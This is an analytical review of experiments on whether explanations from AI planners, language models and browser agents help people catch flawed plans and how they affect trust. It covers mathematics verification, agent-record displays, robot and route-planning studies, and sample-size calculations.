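In more recent experiments, people search for mistakes and only the display varies. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems and asked them whether each was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

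One group read ordinary text. The other three read the same reasoning in an interactive format that showed each quantity in the same colour throughout and placed a summary of the problem beside the solution. One of these groups saw the reasoning as separate steps of text, another as lines of simplified computer code, and the third as a graph that linked each quantity to the ones used to calculate it.

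| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step located | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The first column of results is weak evidence, because nine in ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong without checking any would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average.

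Locating the wrong step is harder to do by suspicion alone, since each solution had between four and seven steps. Here the graph beat ordinary text by 19 percentage points, with the same reasoning on the screen. This is good support for the view. The differences in time between individual displays were not significant, so people found more errors without clearly working faster. (The paper prints identical statistics for its overall tests of accuracy, error location and time, which must be a slip in at least some of them, but its separate comparisons with ordinary text point the same way.)

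These were favourable conditions. The students knew they were looking for errors, and the problem and its solution contained everything they needed to find one.

### Finding errors in an agent's record

Computer-using agents, which operate a web browser on a person's behalf, leave long records of their actions. Few people read these in full. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking and rough judgment, much as the cost-benefit account would predict.

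*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used an agent called Magentic-UI, whose display lists every step with summaries in between. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. For six participants, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of them noticed, and none of those three found the right answer.

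The second study compared three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A prose summary linked its statements to screenshots. The third listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the list of requirements.

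The flowchart did poorly, unlike the graph in the mathematics experiment. The graph showed the numbers at each step, so participants could see a wrong calculation. The flowchart showed a sensible sequence of actions but not how well the agent had carried them out, and several participants accepted wrong answers because the process seemed reasonable.

However, checking took more effort with the list of requirements. People spent about nine minutes on each wrong answer, compared with five for the linked summary, and they went back to the full record most often. The list may have worked by making people do more. Each display also had its own set of tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

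For the third study, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into the full record and linked each item to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. The answers came from an agent running on GPT-5, and half of them were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

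| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught errors 41 seconds faster with the new display, but they didn't catch any more of them. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because people rejected two fewer correct answers. Those who missed an error were considerably more confident with the new display. These figures are rough because there were so few participants. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for the rise in confidence only just excludes it. The study could also easily have missed a real improvement in error detection.

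The cost-benefit account is consistent with this result but didn't predict it. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have evened out the results for the two displays. Several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life, so an easier check might matter more there.

### A cheap check may test only consistency

The main objection to this view is that easy checks often test only whether the explanation is consistent with itself. A plan can fail even if its explanation passes these checks.

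In the experiment by Si and colleagues, when people correctly overruled a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (41% of cases). For example, an explanation from ChatGPT labeled as false a claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then gave his place of death as Massachusetts and his burial place as the Bronx, also in New York. Some readers noticed the same kind of contradiction in Theta's answers. Looking for contradictions works only if the system makes careless mistakes. If a more capable model contradicted itself less often but was still sometimes wrong, people would lose their best clue.

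The display of requirements had a similar weakness. The researchers added the ticks by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as complete received a green tick. Participants often confirmed the easy parts, such as sums or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed the error elsewhere. An explanation that repeats the planner's mistake will also pass such checks.

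The objection concerns the term in the inequality for the chance that a check finds the flaw. Suppose again that one plan in ten is flawed, and that a quick check catches only 30% of the flaws. About one in 14 of the plans that pass will still be flawed. If the operator believes that the check catches 90%, she will estimate one in 91. She has done what the account recommends, but she is too confident in the plans she approves.

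A defender can answer that ease of checking means how easily people can establish whether the plan is sound, so a display that only makes consistency easy to check hasn't improved it. This reading is fair and fits the mazes, where people compared the AI's path with walls that the AI had not drawn. But it makes the designers' task harder, because they have to give people something outside the explanation to compare it with, such as the sources that helped Theta's users.

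A list of the agent's assumptions may be easier to check than a full record. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed this in the full record, but anyone could have checked it at once from a list, because people know where they live. Participants in the later studies liked the lists of assumptions, and two in the second study used them to find errors. The lists did not lead to more detections in the third study, perhaps partly because the tasks were invented. Some participants said that assumptions would be more useful for their own tasks, where they would know which ones were false.

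## Does more detail reliably raise trust in a planner?

The evidence on whether more detail raises trust is mixed. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer answers from language models made people more confident that the answers were right, and fuller displays usually raised stated trust a little when people chose between two vehicles. But in the first RoboLeader experiment, people reported the least trust when the agent gave only a reason for its detours. Results are just as mixed in experiments where people rate planners and robots directly.

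### A reason added to a verdict

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the puzzle in which a robot carries balls between rooms. The 30 online participants each judged two plans from each of four planners. One planner was a conventional search program whose plans were always correct. The other three relied on the language model GPT-4o, and half of their plans were wrong.

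Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 when they first saw a plan, and again after one of three things happened:

- **Verdict.** For the search program and the plain language-model planner, the screen announced whether the plan was correct.
- **Verdict and reason.** For the explained planner, the screen also gave a reason, such as that the robot had failed to move one of the balls to its room.
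- **Revision.** For the revisable planner, the participant picked one of two lines in the plan, and the model rewrote everything from that line on.

| Planner | Trust before | Trust after | Plans judged correctly (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search program | 5.68 | 6.27 | 1.76 |
| Language model, verdict | 3.97 | 3.85 | 1.52 |
| Language model, verdict and reason | not significantly different from verdict alone | not significantly different from verdict alone | 1.76 |
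| Language model, revision | 4.12 | 4.45 | 1.38 |

Explanations did not significantly change trust, but the experiment gave them little opportunity to. People who used the planner without explanations also learned whether each plan was correct. When a plan was correct, the explanation added only that it met the goal conditions, which people could already infer. So the experiment mostly tested whether learning why a plan failed changes trust when people already know that it failed.

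The rise in accuracy from 1.52 to 1.76 was significant, but it doesn't show that explanations helped people find errors. People accepted or rejected the explained plans after the screen showed whether those plans were right, but judged the plain planner's plans before seeing that information. Oddly, they still misjudged 12% of the explained plans. Presumably some people weren't reading the screen or didn't believe it.

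After the intervention, trust was 0.6 points higher for the revisable planner than for the plain one, and accuracy was slightly lower (1.38 versus 1.52), but neither difference was significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may judge a revised plan less critically because they assume the planner has corrected itself. That assumption would be a mistake, since the same model wrote the revision. However, people who used the plain planner had just learned that half of its plans were wrong, while people who used the revisable planner were told nothing similar. This could explain much of the gap in trust, which was only 0.15 points before the intervention.

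Plan correctness had a much larger effect. People trusted the search program 1.7 points more than the plain language-model planner before the verdict and 2.4 points more after it.

### Liking an explanation and trusting a planner

People can prefer one explanation to another without trusting the planner any more. Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022), in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, asked 247 online workers to check the delivery routes that four simulated bots proposed for a fleet of trucks. The bots' routes ranged in quality from 40% to 100% of the best possible result. Participants first received a written explanation of the bots' method, a flowchart, a set of worked tables or no explanation.

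At the end, everyone saw all three explanations. The written one was the first choice of 40%, compared with 32% for the flowchart and 28% for the tables, and people also rated it easiest to understand. But in their comments, more people favoured the tables (40%) than the written explanation (32%). Frame and colleagues had predicted that more detailed explanations would raise trust in the bots, but they don't report whether the kind of explanation affected trust, so their results don't show that the simple explanation led to the most trust.

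Trust depended only loosely on the bots' accuracy, which accounted for about 2% to 7% of the variation in trust, depending on the scenario. People produced worse routes with each of the three imperfect bots than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues suggest that people stayed close to the bots' wrong routes even when they distrusted the bots. That may be right, but nobody in the experiment worked without a bot. Anyone who left the perfect bot's routes unchanged had the best possible answer, so people may have done no worse with the imperfect bots than they would have done alone.

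Asking people whether their trust has grown raises a different problem. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, had 27 people play the commander of a search-and-rescue robot. The commander's map could be out of date because rubble had blocked some paths and opened others. The robot proposed a route, and the player decided whether it was the best one or merely workable. The player could give up a few points for an explanation, which consisted of corrections to the map.

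Each explanation gave the player, at random, every difference between the two maps, only those that affected actions in the plan, or the fewest corrections that would prove the route was the best. Players who asked for explanations mostly judged the routes correctly, and a majority of players strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased during the study.

But Chakraborti and colleagues had no comparison group without explanations, and all of the robot's plans were workable. Trust might have grown just as much from watching the robot propose one good route after another. Each player could also receive all three amounts of detail, so a single rating at the end doesn't show which amount was responsible.

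### Live steps and complete reasons

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) divided 150 people into five groups and showed them two videos of a robot trying to open a medicine bottle, one in which it succeeded and one in which it failed. A comparison group saw only the videos. The other groups also saw either a live diagram of the robot's planned steps, a live picture of the forces on its gripper, both, or a short text at the end summarising why the robot had succeeded or failed.

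Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. Afterwards they watched a new video without explanation and predicted the robot's next action from eight options. The averages come from the supplement to Edmonds and colleagues' paper.

| Explanation | Trust (0 to 100) | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59% |
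| Forces | 75.7 | 54% |
| Planned steps | 81.9 | 64% |
| Planned steps and forces | 82.6 | 64% |

The live diagram of steps raised trust by about ten points. Adding the forces to the diagram put much more on the screen but made almost no further difference to trust. The text summary helped people predict what the robot would do but did not raise trust, the opposite of what people who worry about persuasive explanations would expect.

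Edmonds and colleagues suggest that live steps make the robot seem to be actively making rational decisions. If so, a robot about to fail could give the same impression. The experiment can't show whether it would, because participants never had to approve or reject a plan. The evidence on trust is also weaker than the evidence on prediction. The significant differences in trust had p-values between 0.019 and 0.030, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for comparing five groups in pairs.

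More complete explanations can even earn less trust than brief ones. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied software agents that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Such an agent can list every belief and goal behind an action, or it can give a contrastive explanation, which covers only why it did one thing instead of another. If a pancake robot mixes batter by hand, the full explanation is that it wants to make pancakes, wants to make pancake mix and has no mixer, while the contrastive explanation is only that it has no mixer.

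Winikoff analysed responses from 104 online participants, who read about this robot and a search-and-rescue drone. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.0 with full explanations and 3.5 with contrastive ones. For the drone, it was 3.17 and 3.67. Both differences were statistically significant. Median trust among people who read no explanations fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. (Winikoff later swaps the robot and drone medians for full explanations, but this doesn't change the order of the groups.) In two of the six situations, people with full explanations were also less confident than people with no explanations that the system had done the right thing.

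This is good evidence that adding reasons doesn't reliably raise trust, but it's less clear that length was the cause. In two of the three drone situations, the full explanation referred to guiding a rescuer, when the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies. This mistake, which the contrastive explanations left out, gave attentive readers a good reason to trust the drone less. The pancake explanations had no such error, only repetition and some obvious goals, so Winikoff's suggestion that people lose trust when an explanation is too long or complex fits them better.

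Winikoff also excluded 27 people because their answers to two sets of questions about trust were inconsistent. This probably removed some careless answers, but excluding people based on the outcome can distort a comparison between groups.

### What a non-significant difference means

Many of these results are null, meaning that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. A difference usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A result can be null because the explanation had no effect, or because the study was too small or its measurements too noisy to detect one.

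A confidence interval helps tell these cases apart because it shows which effects are compatible with the data. People who saw the forces on the medicine-bottle robot's gripper trusted it 4.0 points more than people who saw no explanation. Edmonds and colleagues concluded from the lack of significance that such explanations are not an effective way to gain trust. But the 95% interval, calculated from their averages and standard deviations, runs from about −4.5 to 12.5 points. Showing the forces may have slightly lowered trust, or raised it as much as showing the planned steps did.

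The same applies to Chen's revisable planner. If the 60 ratings of each planner were independent, the interval for the 0.6-point difference in trust would run from about −0.2 to 1.4. This is approximate, because each person rated every planner twice. Still, the experiment doesn't rule out an increase of more than one point, which would be large on a seven-point scale. On the same assumption, the experiment would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if explanations changed trust by at least a little over one point.

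(The paper's effect sizes don't help here. They come from Z-scores that don't match the p-values. For one change in trust, the paper gives a p-value of 0.72, meaning no evidence of a change, and a Z-score of −5.15, which would be overwhelming evidence of one.)

To show that detail makes no important difference to trust, researchers have to decide how large a difference would matter and then collect enough data to rule it out, not just report that they found no significant effect.

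### How many people would it take?

Suppose that people reject 50% of flawed plans with a short explanation, and that a longer one raises this to 60%. Most operators would want to know about such an improvement. If each person judges one flawed plan with one of the two explanations, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rejection rates. The factor of 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The result is about 385 people per group, or 770 in total.

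Researchers need fewer participants if each person judges several flawed plans, or sees both kinds of explanation so that her responses to the two can be compared. The table uses an assumed correlation of 0.2 between one person's judgments, because some people reject more plans than others.

| Flawed plans per person with each explanation she sees | Total people if each sees one explanation | Total people if each sees both |
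|---|---|---|
| 1 | 770 | 310 |
| 4 | 310 | 77 |
| 10 | 215 | 31 |

The last column assumes that detail helps everyone equally, which is optimistic. If the benefit varied between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 31 in the bottom row would become about 48. Participants would also have to judge sound plans, to rule out the possibility that detail just makes them more suspicious of all plans. Showing the same ten-point improvement in telling flawed plans from sound ones could take up to twice as many people.

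Chen and colleagues' design is closest to the one in the first row of the last column. Each participant saw every planner but judged only two plans from each. With 30 people instead of 310, such an experiment would miss a real ten-point improvement about six times out of seven, and could reliably detect only a change of about 30 points.

A rise in trust is much easier to detect than a rise in how often people catch planner errors. Given the spread of ratings in the medicine-bottle experiment, it would take about 45 people per group to detect a ten-point rise in trust on the 100-point scale, compared with 385 to detect a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of people who reject a single flawed plan. A small experiment can therefore appear to show that detail raised trust but had no effect on error detection, even if it improved both. This difference could account for some of the evidence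 that detail raises trust without improving error detection.

In the vehicle experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 131 people each judged 25 wrong recommendations with each amount of detail. The rejection rate rose only from 72% to 73% with more detail. An experiment of that size would almost certainly have revealed a ten-point improvement.

### Whose trust rose, and for how long

Stated trust rose most clearly when people saw a live view of a robot's planned steps or a fuller display of how an aid compared two vehicles. Longer written answers raised people's confidence in those answers. Complete lists of reasons did worse than short ones in Winikoff's experiment, and reasons for a failure that people already knew about made no detectable difference. People reported high trust in the long plans that He and colleagues tested, but nobody saw a short version for comparison.

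Two robot experiments add evidence that explanations raise trust, though not that longer ones raise it more. In *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, making a robot more explainable increased people's trust in its performance and their moral trust in it. *Transparent Interaction Based Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration* reports that explanations raised trust in a robot that works alongside people. Participants also believed that the explanations let them know when they could and couldn't trust the robot. A test with flawed plans should check this belief, since people could hold it and still approve those plans.

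Almost all of these people were new to the system they were judging, and the effect may fade as they gain experience with it. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020), people worked on their own task while supervising a robot. At first, those who had been told how the robot would behave concentrated more on their own task, at the risk of neglecting the robot. After several trials, people trusted the robot equally whether or not they had received the explanation. Their survey answers did not reflect these changes, so a questionnaire can miss a shift in how closely people supervise a robot.

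An explanation may also take time to work. In Hunt (2025), *When Robots Say No*, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that declined to help them immediately. Their trust initially fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained why, but it recovered better over time with an explanation. A single rating straight after the refusal would have missed this benefit. Similarly, observing only the first trials in Rosenthal and Carter's study would have hidden the fact that the effect on people's behaviour was temporary.

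People also differ in how much they trust any system, whatever the explanation. In Winikoff's experiment, people's general trust in technology correlated with their trust in the pancake robot (0.52) and the drone (0.38). Among Frame's online workers, those who said they were more familiar with algorithms trusted the bots more (a correlation of 0.25) and produced worse routes (−0.34). Frame and colleagues suggest that these people relied too much on inaccurate bots. But the workers rated their own familiarity, and people who exaggerate their expertise in an online survey may also take less care over the routes.

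## Does the added detail reveal the error?

An explanation can help someone catch a planner error only if it differs from the one a sound plan would have. The explanation that the ball-carrying robot takes two balls first "because it has two arms" is true whether the rest of the plan delivers all four balls or leaves one behind. Some other details would reveal the missing ball but not other errors, such as a wasted trip.

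### Four flawed plans

Here are four flawed versions of the robot's eleven-action plan:

- The impossible pickup. The robot takes two balls across, then picks up the other two without going back to the room they are in. This plan has nine actions, and the robot gets stuck at the sixth.
- The missing ball. The robot takes two balls across, goes back for one more, and finishes with the last ball still in the first room.
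- The extra trip. The robot takes the last two balls across one at a time, which brings the total to 13 actions.
- The locked door. The robot follows the eleven-action plan through a door that the planner's model wrongly records as open. It could have used a hallway instead, where each crossing takes two moves.

A conventional search program returns only plans that work according to its model, so it will attempt the impossible pickup or leave a ball behind only if the model or the goal contains a mistake. But Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* that such programs commonly return a valid plan rather than the best one. Their plans can therefore easily include the extra trip. They will also use the locked door if the model records it as open.

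Language models can make all four errors, and people can easily overlook an illegal action. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a worked example of a ball-moving problem. In the printed version, the initial state puts "robot2" in room 1, but the solution begins with robot 1 leaving room 2.

### What each kind of explanation would show

The barest description of a plan is its list of actions. Three kinds of explanation add something to the list:

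- A causal-link explanation connects an action that makes a fact true to a later action that needs that fact. For example, the robot moves back to the first room because it has to be there to pick up ball 3.
- A subgoal explanation names the part of the goal that an action serves, such as delivering ball 3.
- A contrastive explanation, for a whole plan, compares it with the alternative that the reader asks about.

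The table shows what a reader could learn from each about the four flawed plans.

| Flaw | Action list | Causal-link explanation | Subgoal explanation | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible pickup | Visible to a reader who keeps track of the balls | Visible, because nothing puts the balls in that room | No sign of it: the pickup is "to deliver ball 3" | Looks like an advantage: the legal plan is two actions longer |
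| Missing ball | Visible to a reader who counts three drops instead of four | No sign of it: every listed action has a purpose | Visible, because no action serves ball 4 | Visible if the reader asks why ball 4 stays behind |
| Extra trip | Both trips are visible, but not that one is enough | No sign of it: each trip has a valid reason | A hint: balls 3 and 4 have separate trips | Visible if the reader asks for a single trip, which saves two actions |
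| Locked door | The door may be visible, but not whether it is open | Visible to a reader who knows that the door is locked | No sign of it: the move is "to deliver balls 1 and 2" | Looks like an advantage: the hallway takes three more actions |

No kind of explanation reveals all four errors, and a contrastive explanation can make two of the flawed plans look better than the plans that would work. A designer who doesn't know which errors the planner tends to make may therefore add the wrong kind of detail.

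The table is based on the assumption that causal-link explanations cover both what an action needs and what it makes possible. Some give only the second, so the table overstates how much those explanations reveal. For example, "Pick up ball 3 so that the robot can drop it" doesn't reveal that the ball is in another room or mention the door.

### Asking for a different plan

Krarup and colleagues developed software that produces a contrastive explanation by turning the user's question into a constraint, adding it to the planner's model and running the planner again. The user compares the new plan with the old one and can then ask another question. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a web-based tool of this kind and lists as an advantage that users can directly compare the planner's plan with the one they had in mind.

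People seem to ask such questions. When Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants plans for three scenarios, 157 of their 168 questions began with "why". Participants asked 75 times why the plan included an action at all, 35 times why it used one action instead of another, and only 17 times why it left an action out, which is the kind of question that would uncover the missing ball. This may be because the plans had few noticeable gaps. Still, a reader has to think of ball 4 before she can ask about it, and by then she has almost found the error.

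Contrastive questions are most promising for inefficient plans. In a test without human users, Krarup and colleagues generated 840 questions about plans for crew schedules, warehouse deliveries and lifts. The questions were random and didn't target weaknesses in the plans, but on the harder problems many of the answers were better plans than the originals. The largest improvement cut a plan's duration by about a third, or 85 of 256 units.

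However, the planner found no answer in time for 86 of the questions, and some of the plans it found were much worse than the originals. A poor alternative may mean that the original plan is good, or only that the planner searched badly the second time. If an operator asks why the robot makes the extra trip and the planner returns a 15-action alternative, she would wrongly conclude that the 13-action plan was efficient.

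The tool in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* lets users try two planners and compare the resulting explanations. A second planner may well find a better plan that the first missed. But if both use the same model, both will send the robot through the locked door.

### Valid reasons from a mistaken model

The locked door is especially hard to detect because the planner's reasons can be valid within its model and still mislead. For example, if the operator asks why the robot uses the door rather than the hallway, the planner finds the best hallway plan, which has 14 actions, and reports that it takes three more actions than the plan through the door.

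The comparison is correct if the door is open, but it is based on that assumption, and the operator needs to know whether the assumption is true. The door is actually closed, so the robot will stop at its third action with a ball in each arm.

Further questions of the same kind won't remove the assumption. Krarup and colleagues define the restricted model formally. If Π is the planner's model and φ is the constraint from the user's question, the planner solves a new model, Π × φ, which satisfies this condition:

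every plan for Π × φ is also a plan for Π, and satisfies φ

A question can therefore only rule plans out. If the model wrongly records the door as open, an operator who knows better can forbid the robot to use it and get a hallway plan that works, although the comparison will make that plan look wasteful. If the model wrongly records an open door as locked, no question will get her a plan that uses the door until someone corrects the model.

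Comparing the planner's model with the operator's would show that they disagree about the door, but not which of them is right. In Chakraborti and colleagues' search-and-rescue game, the robot's explanations corrected the commander's outdated map. If the robot's map had been the outdated one, the same method would have replaced the commander's true beliefs with false ones.

A causal-link explanation can do better if it states the facts an action depends on, in this case that the door is open. But as with the claim that the robot has two working arms, only someone who already knows the statement is false can spot the mistake.

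People may also stop examining the model once they are used to it. Krarup and colleagues describe an automated drilling system whose users first asked mainly about the model as a whole, to make sure it was correct. As they came to trust the system, they asked more about individual actions. This order is sensible if the model stays accurate, but users may miss a later change that makes the model wrong, such as someone locking a door that the model treats as open.

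### Reasons that a language model writes

A program can compute causal links and subgoals directly from the plan and the planner's model, so the explanation matches the plan even when both are wrong about the world. A language model can write reasons that don't match the plan, such as that the robot goes back for the other two balls when the plan contains no such trip. A reader may notice the impossible pickup by comparing this sentence with the action list, but will think the plan is fine if they rely on the sentence alone.

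The difference matters most for plans that can't be carried out. A program can't find a complete set of causal links for the impossible pickup, because neither the initial state nor any action puts the balls in the second room, but a language model can write a fluent reason for every step, including that one. If Steyvers and colleagues are right that models write whatever makes their chosen answer look likely, fluent reasons for bad steps may be common.

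Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, discuss an earlier system that learned to explain an agent's behaviour from explanations by people without technical expertise. They argue that such explanations don't reveal the agent's actual decision process and so can't distinguish between failures that look alike. A robot may fail to grasp a cup because its arm can't reach it or because another object hides the cup from its camera, and an explanation that merely sounds right could give either reason.

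Reasons written by a language model have a possible advantage over computed ones because they might include facts missing from the planner's model, such as that offices often lock their doors at night. That could prompt the operator to check the door. It is less clear how often a language model would include facts that count against its own plan.

### Naming the meal

The best evidence that a small amount of the right detail can reveal errors comes from a cooking game. In *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, Das, Kim and Chernova (2022) had participants control a chef who prepares several meals, each with its own delivery time. An adviser called Manager Molly, which ran on a conventional planner, recommended the next action. If participants did something else, the planner made a new plan from the new situation.

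Recommendations came in three forms. The simplest gave only the action, such as "Chop the tomato." The causal-link version added what the action made possible, here every meal that needs chopped tomato ("for the salad meal or pasta meal or veggie burger meal"). The subgoal version added only the meal the action was meant for ("for the salad meal").

In the paper's four examples, the subgoal explanations total 38 words and the causal-link explanations total 42, so the subgoal explanations weren't more detailed in the sense of being longer. One pair is identical because the action, finishing the broth, leads directly to the finished soup.

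Das, Kim and Chernova recruited 120 online workers and excluded those who made no effort to play, which left 105. They divided these into seven groups of 15. One group had no adviser. Three groups received the three forms of recommendation from an adviser that was always right, and three received them from an adviser that was right about 85% of the time. (The formula in the paper would make the advice wrong 85% of the time, but the text makes clear that this is a slip.)

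Each participant played five games:

1. A tutorial, in which they made a burrito.
2. A practice game with two meals.
3. Two games with three meals each, called Italian Bistro and Asian Fusion, in random order. The researchers warned participants that Molly might give poor advice and asked them to identify it.
4. A final game with three new meals and no adviser.

With the unreliable adviser, all three groups followed good advice at similarly high rates, but people who saw subgoal explanations avoided more of the bad advice. Compared with both the recommendation alone and the causal-link explanation, this difference was statistically significant in Asian Fusion but not in Italian Bistro.

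People avoided more bad advice without rejecting noticeably more good advice, so d', which measures how well they told the two apart, probably rose. This result is unusual and encouraging because most of the experiments on choosing between vehicles found improvements mainly in how often people accepted good advice.

The benefit in Asian Fusion is also uncertain. The test statistics imply that it was about one standard deviation, which is large. But with 15 people per group, a difference had to be about 0.9 of a standard deviation to be statistically significant, so the experiment could detect only large effects, and the ones it found are probably smaller than measured. The null result in Italian Bistro is just as uncertain.

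The difference between the two games is still puzzling. Subgoal explanations should help most when one action could serve several meals, as in Italian Bistro, where all three meals use tomatoes.

### Why did the subgoal reveal these errors?

The answer probably lies in how the researchers created the bad advice. They replaced the right action for one meal with an action for another meal that was due later. Every recommendation was therefore sensible at some point, and the game prevented illegal actions, so following bad advice only caused delay.

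Suppose the salad is due before the pasta, and Molly recommends chopping a tomato. The recommendation alone looks reasonable because the salad needs a tomato, and it still looks reasonable with the causal-link explanation because the salad is on the list. But if Molly also gives the subgoal, "for the pasta meal", a participant can easily spot the error by glancing at the delivery times on the screen, which show that the pasta can wait.

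Naming the meal would have left many other errors hidden. If the planner's model had the wrong cooking time for broth, Molly might recommend taking it off the heat too early. The explanation "Finish cooking the broth for preparing the soup" would name the right meal without revealing the mistake. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an explanation can reveal the error it happens to describe, but not that subgoals reveal planner errors in general.

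Catching more bad advice also didn't clearly lead to better results while participants were using the unreliable adviser. Das, Kim and Chernova measured how late the meals were and report no significant difference between the three groups with the unreliable adviser. The significant benefits of subgoal explanations in these two games all involve the group whose adviser was always right.

The final game gives stronger evidence of a practical benefit. People who had used the unreliable adviser with subgoal explanations delivered their meals with significantly less delay than people who had used it with recommendations alone. They seem to have learned how to organise the work, which may also explain why they rejected bad advice, since people who know which meal comes next can judge a recommendation themselves.

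The experiment didn't measure trust, so it can't show whether subgoals made people trust the adviser more. In a separate study, 20 people watched 25 short videos of the chef and preferred subgoal explanations to the other two forms. But all the actions in the videos were correct, so people may have preferred the form that was clearest when nothing was wrong.

### Explaining a robot that has already stopped

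Explanations can also help people work out why a plan has failed. In the first experiment by Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 70 people watched a simulated robot try to move an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Each time, something went wrong and the robot stopped. Participants identified the cause and chose a remedy, first for six failures without explanations and then for twelve more.

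One group received no explanation. The others learned which action had failed, as in "Robot could not find the object." Some also received the reason ("because the object is hidden from view"), the last action the robot had completed, or both.

People were significantly better at identifying the cause when explanations gave the reason than when they left it out. Explanations that included the last completed action were better than no explanation, but not significantly better than explanations that omitted this history, so it is uncertain whether the history itself helps.

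Identifying why a robot stopped is a different task from detecting a planner error. Participants could see that the robot had stopped, so they knew something was wrong, and the researchers assumed the plan was sound. An operator who approves a plan in advance has no such warning. The most helpful explanations also nearly stated the answer, since they included the phrase "hidden from view", which was the cause participants had to identify.

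In a second experiment with 41 people, a small neural network generated the explanations. People improved about as much with these as with the researchers' own explanations. The researchers trained ten versions of the network and used the best one in the experiment. On average, the ten versions explained failures in an unfamiliar office correctly 82% of the time. Some versions gave the wrong cause, for example by attributing a fault in the robot's controller to an object's position. Someone who believed this would move the object without fixing the fault. Das, Banerjee and Chernova don't report separately how people did when the explanation was wrong, which would be the most relevant result for error detection.

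### Showing what a plan gives up

Sometimes a plan leaves out a goal because it can't achieve all of them. For example, the robot might have enough battery for only ten actions. Delivering three balls takes nine actions and delivering four takes eleven, so it can deliver any three balls but not all four. If the operator asks why ball 4 stays behind, a useful answer is that delivering it would mean leaving one of the other balls.

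Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, tested explanations of this kind. Before the user asks anything, their software finds every minimal set of conflicting goals. No plan can achieve all the goals in such a set, but if the user gives up any one of them, a plan can achieve the rest. The example has only one such set, which contains all four deliveries. When a user asks why a plan doesn't achieve a goal, the software looks up the sets containing that goal and lists what the user would have to give up to achieve it.

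Eifler, Brandao and colleagues note in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, an earlier version of the study, that these answers hold for every possible alternative plan, while related methods compare the original plan with only one. This makes the answers more reliable, because a poor alternative can't make the original plan look good.

In principle, the method could also reveal the missing ball. If the robot has enough battery for eleven actions, the software would show that the plan could deliver ball 4 as well. But if the battery level in the model is lower than the robot's actual level, the software's explanation would justify leaving the ball behind.

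Eifler and colleagues ran the experiment in three settings with 100 people in each. Only half could ask questions. In one setting, a parent had to fit shopping, sports and music lessons into an afternoon. The others involved delivering packages with limited fuel and collecting data on Mars. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and participants earned a bonus for plans with more points. They chose which goals to enforce, looked at the resulting plan and tried again, for up to 30 minutes.

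For the parent's afternoon, people who could ask questions found significantly better combinations of goals throughout the session. For the packages, their advantage became significant after about 15 minutes. For the Mars rover, they were ahead early on, but the other group had almost caught up by the end, and the difference was not significant. The rover setting was the most complicated, with 102 sets of conflicting goals, compared with 25 for the parent and 37 for the packages.

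The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of the explanations, because the researchers excluded people who could ask questions but never did, and had no equivalent way to exclude less engaged people from the other group. Users' helpfulness ratings were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. They averaged about 6 out of 7 in all three settings, although the measured benefit differed considerably.

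The experiment measured whether people found better trade-offs, not whether they detected errors. The researchers didn't plant flawed plans or false answers, and participants never had to reject a plan because it was wrong. Someone who understands which goals conflict may be better prepared to notice a needless omission, but the experiment didn't test this.

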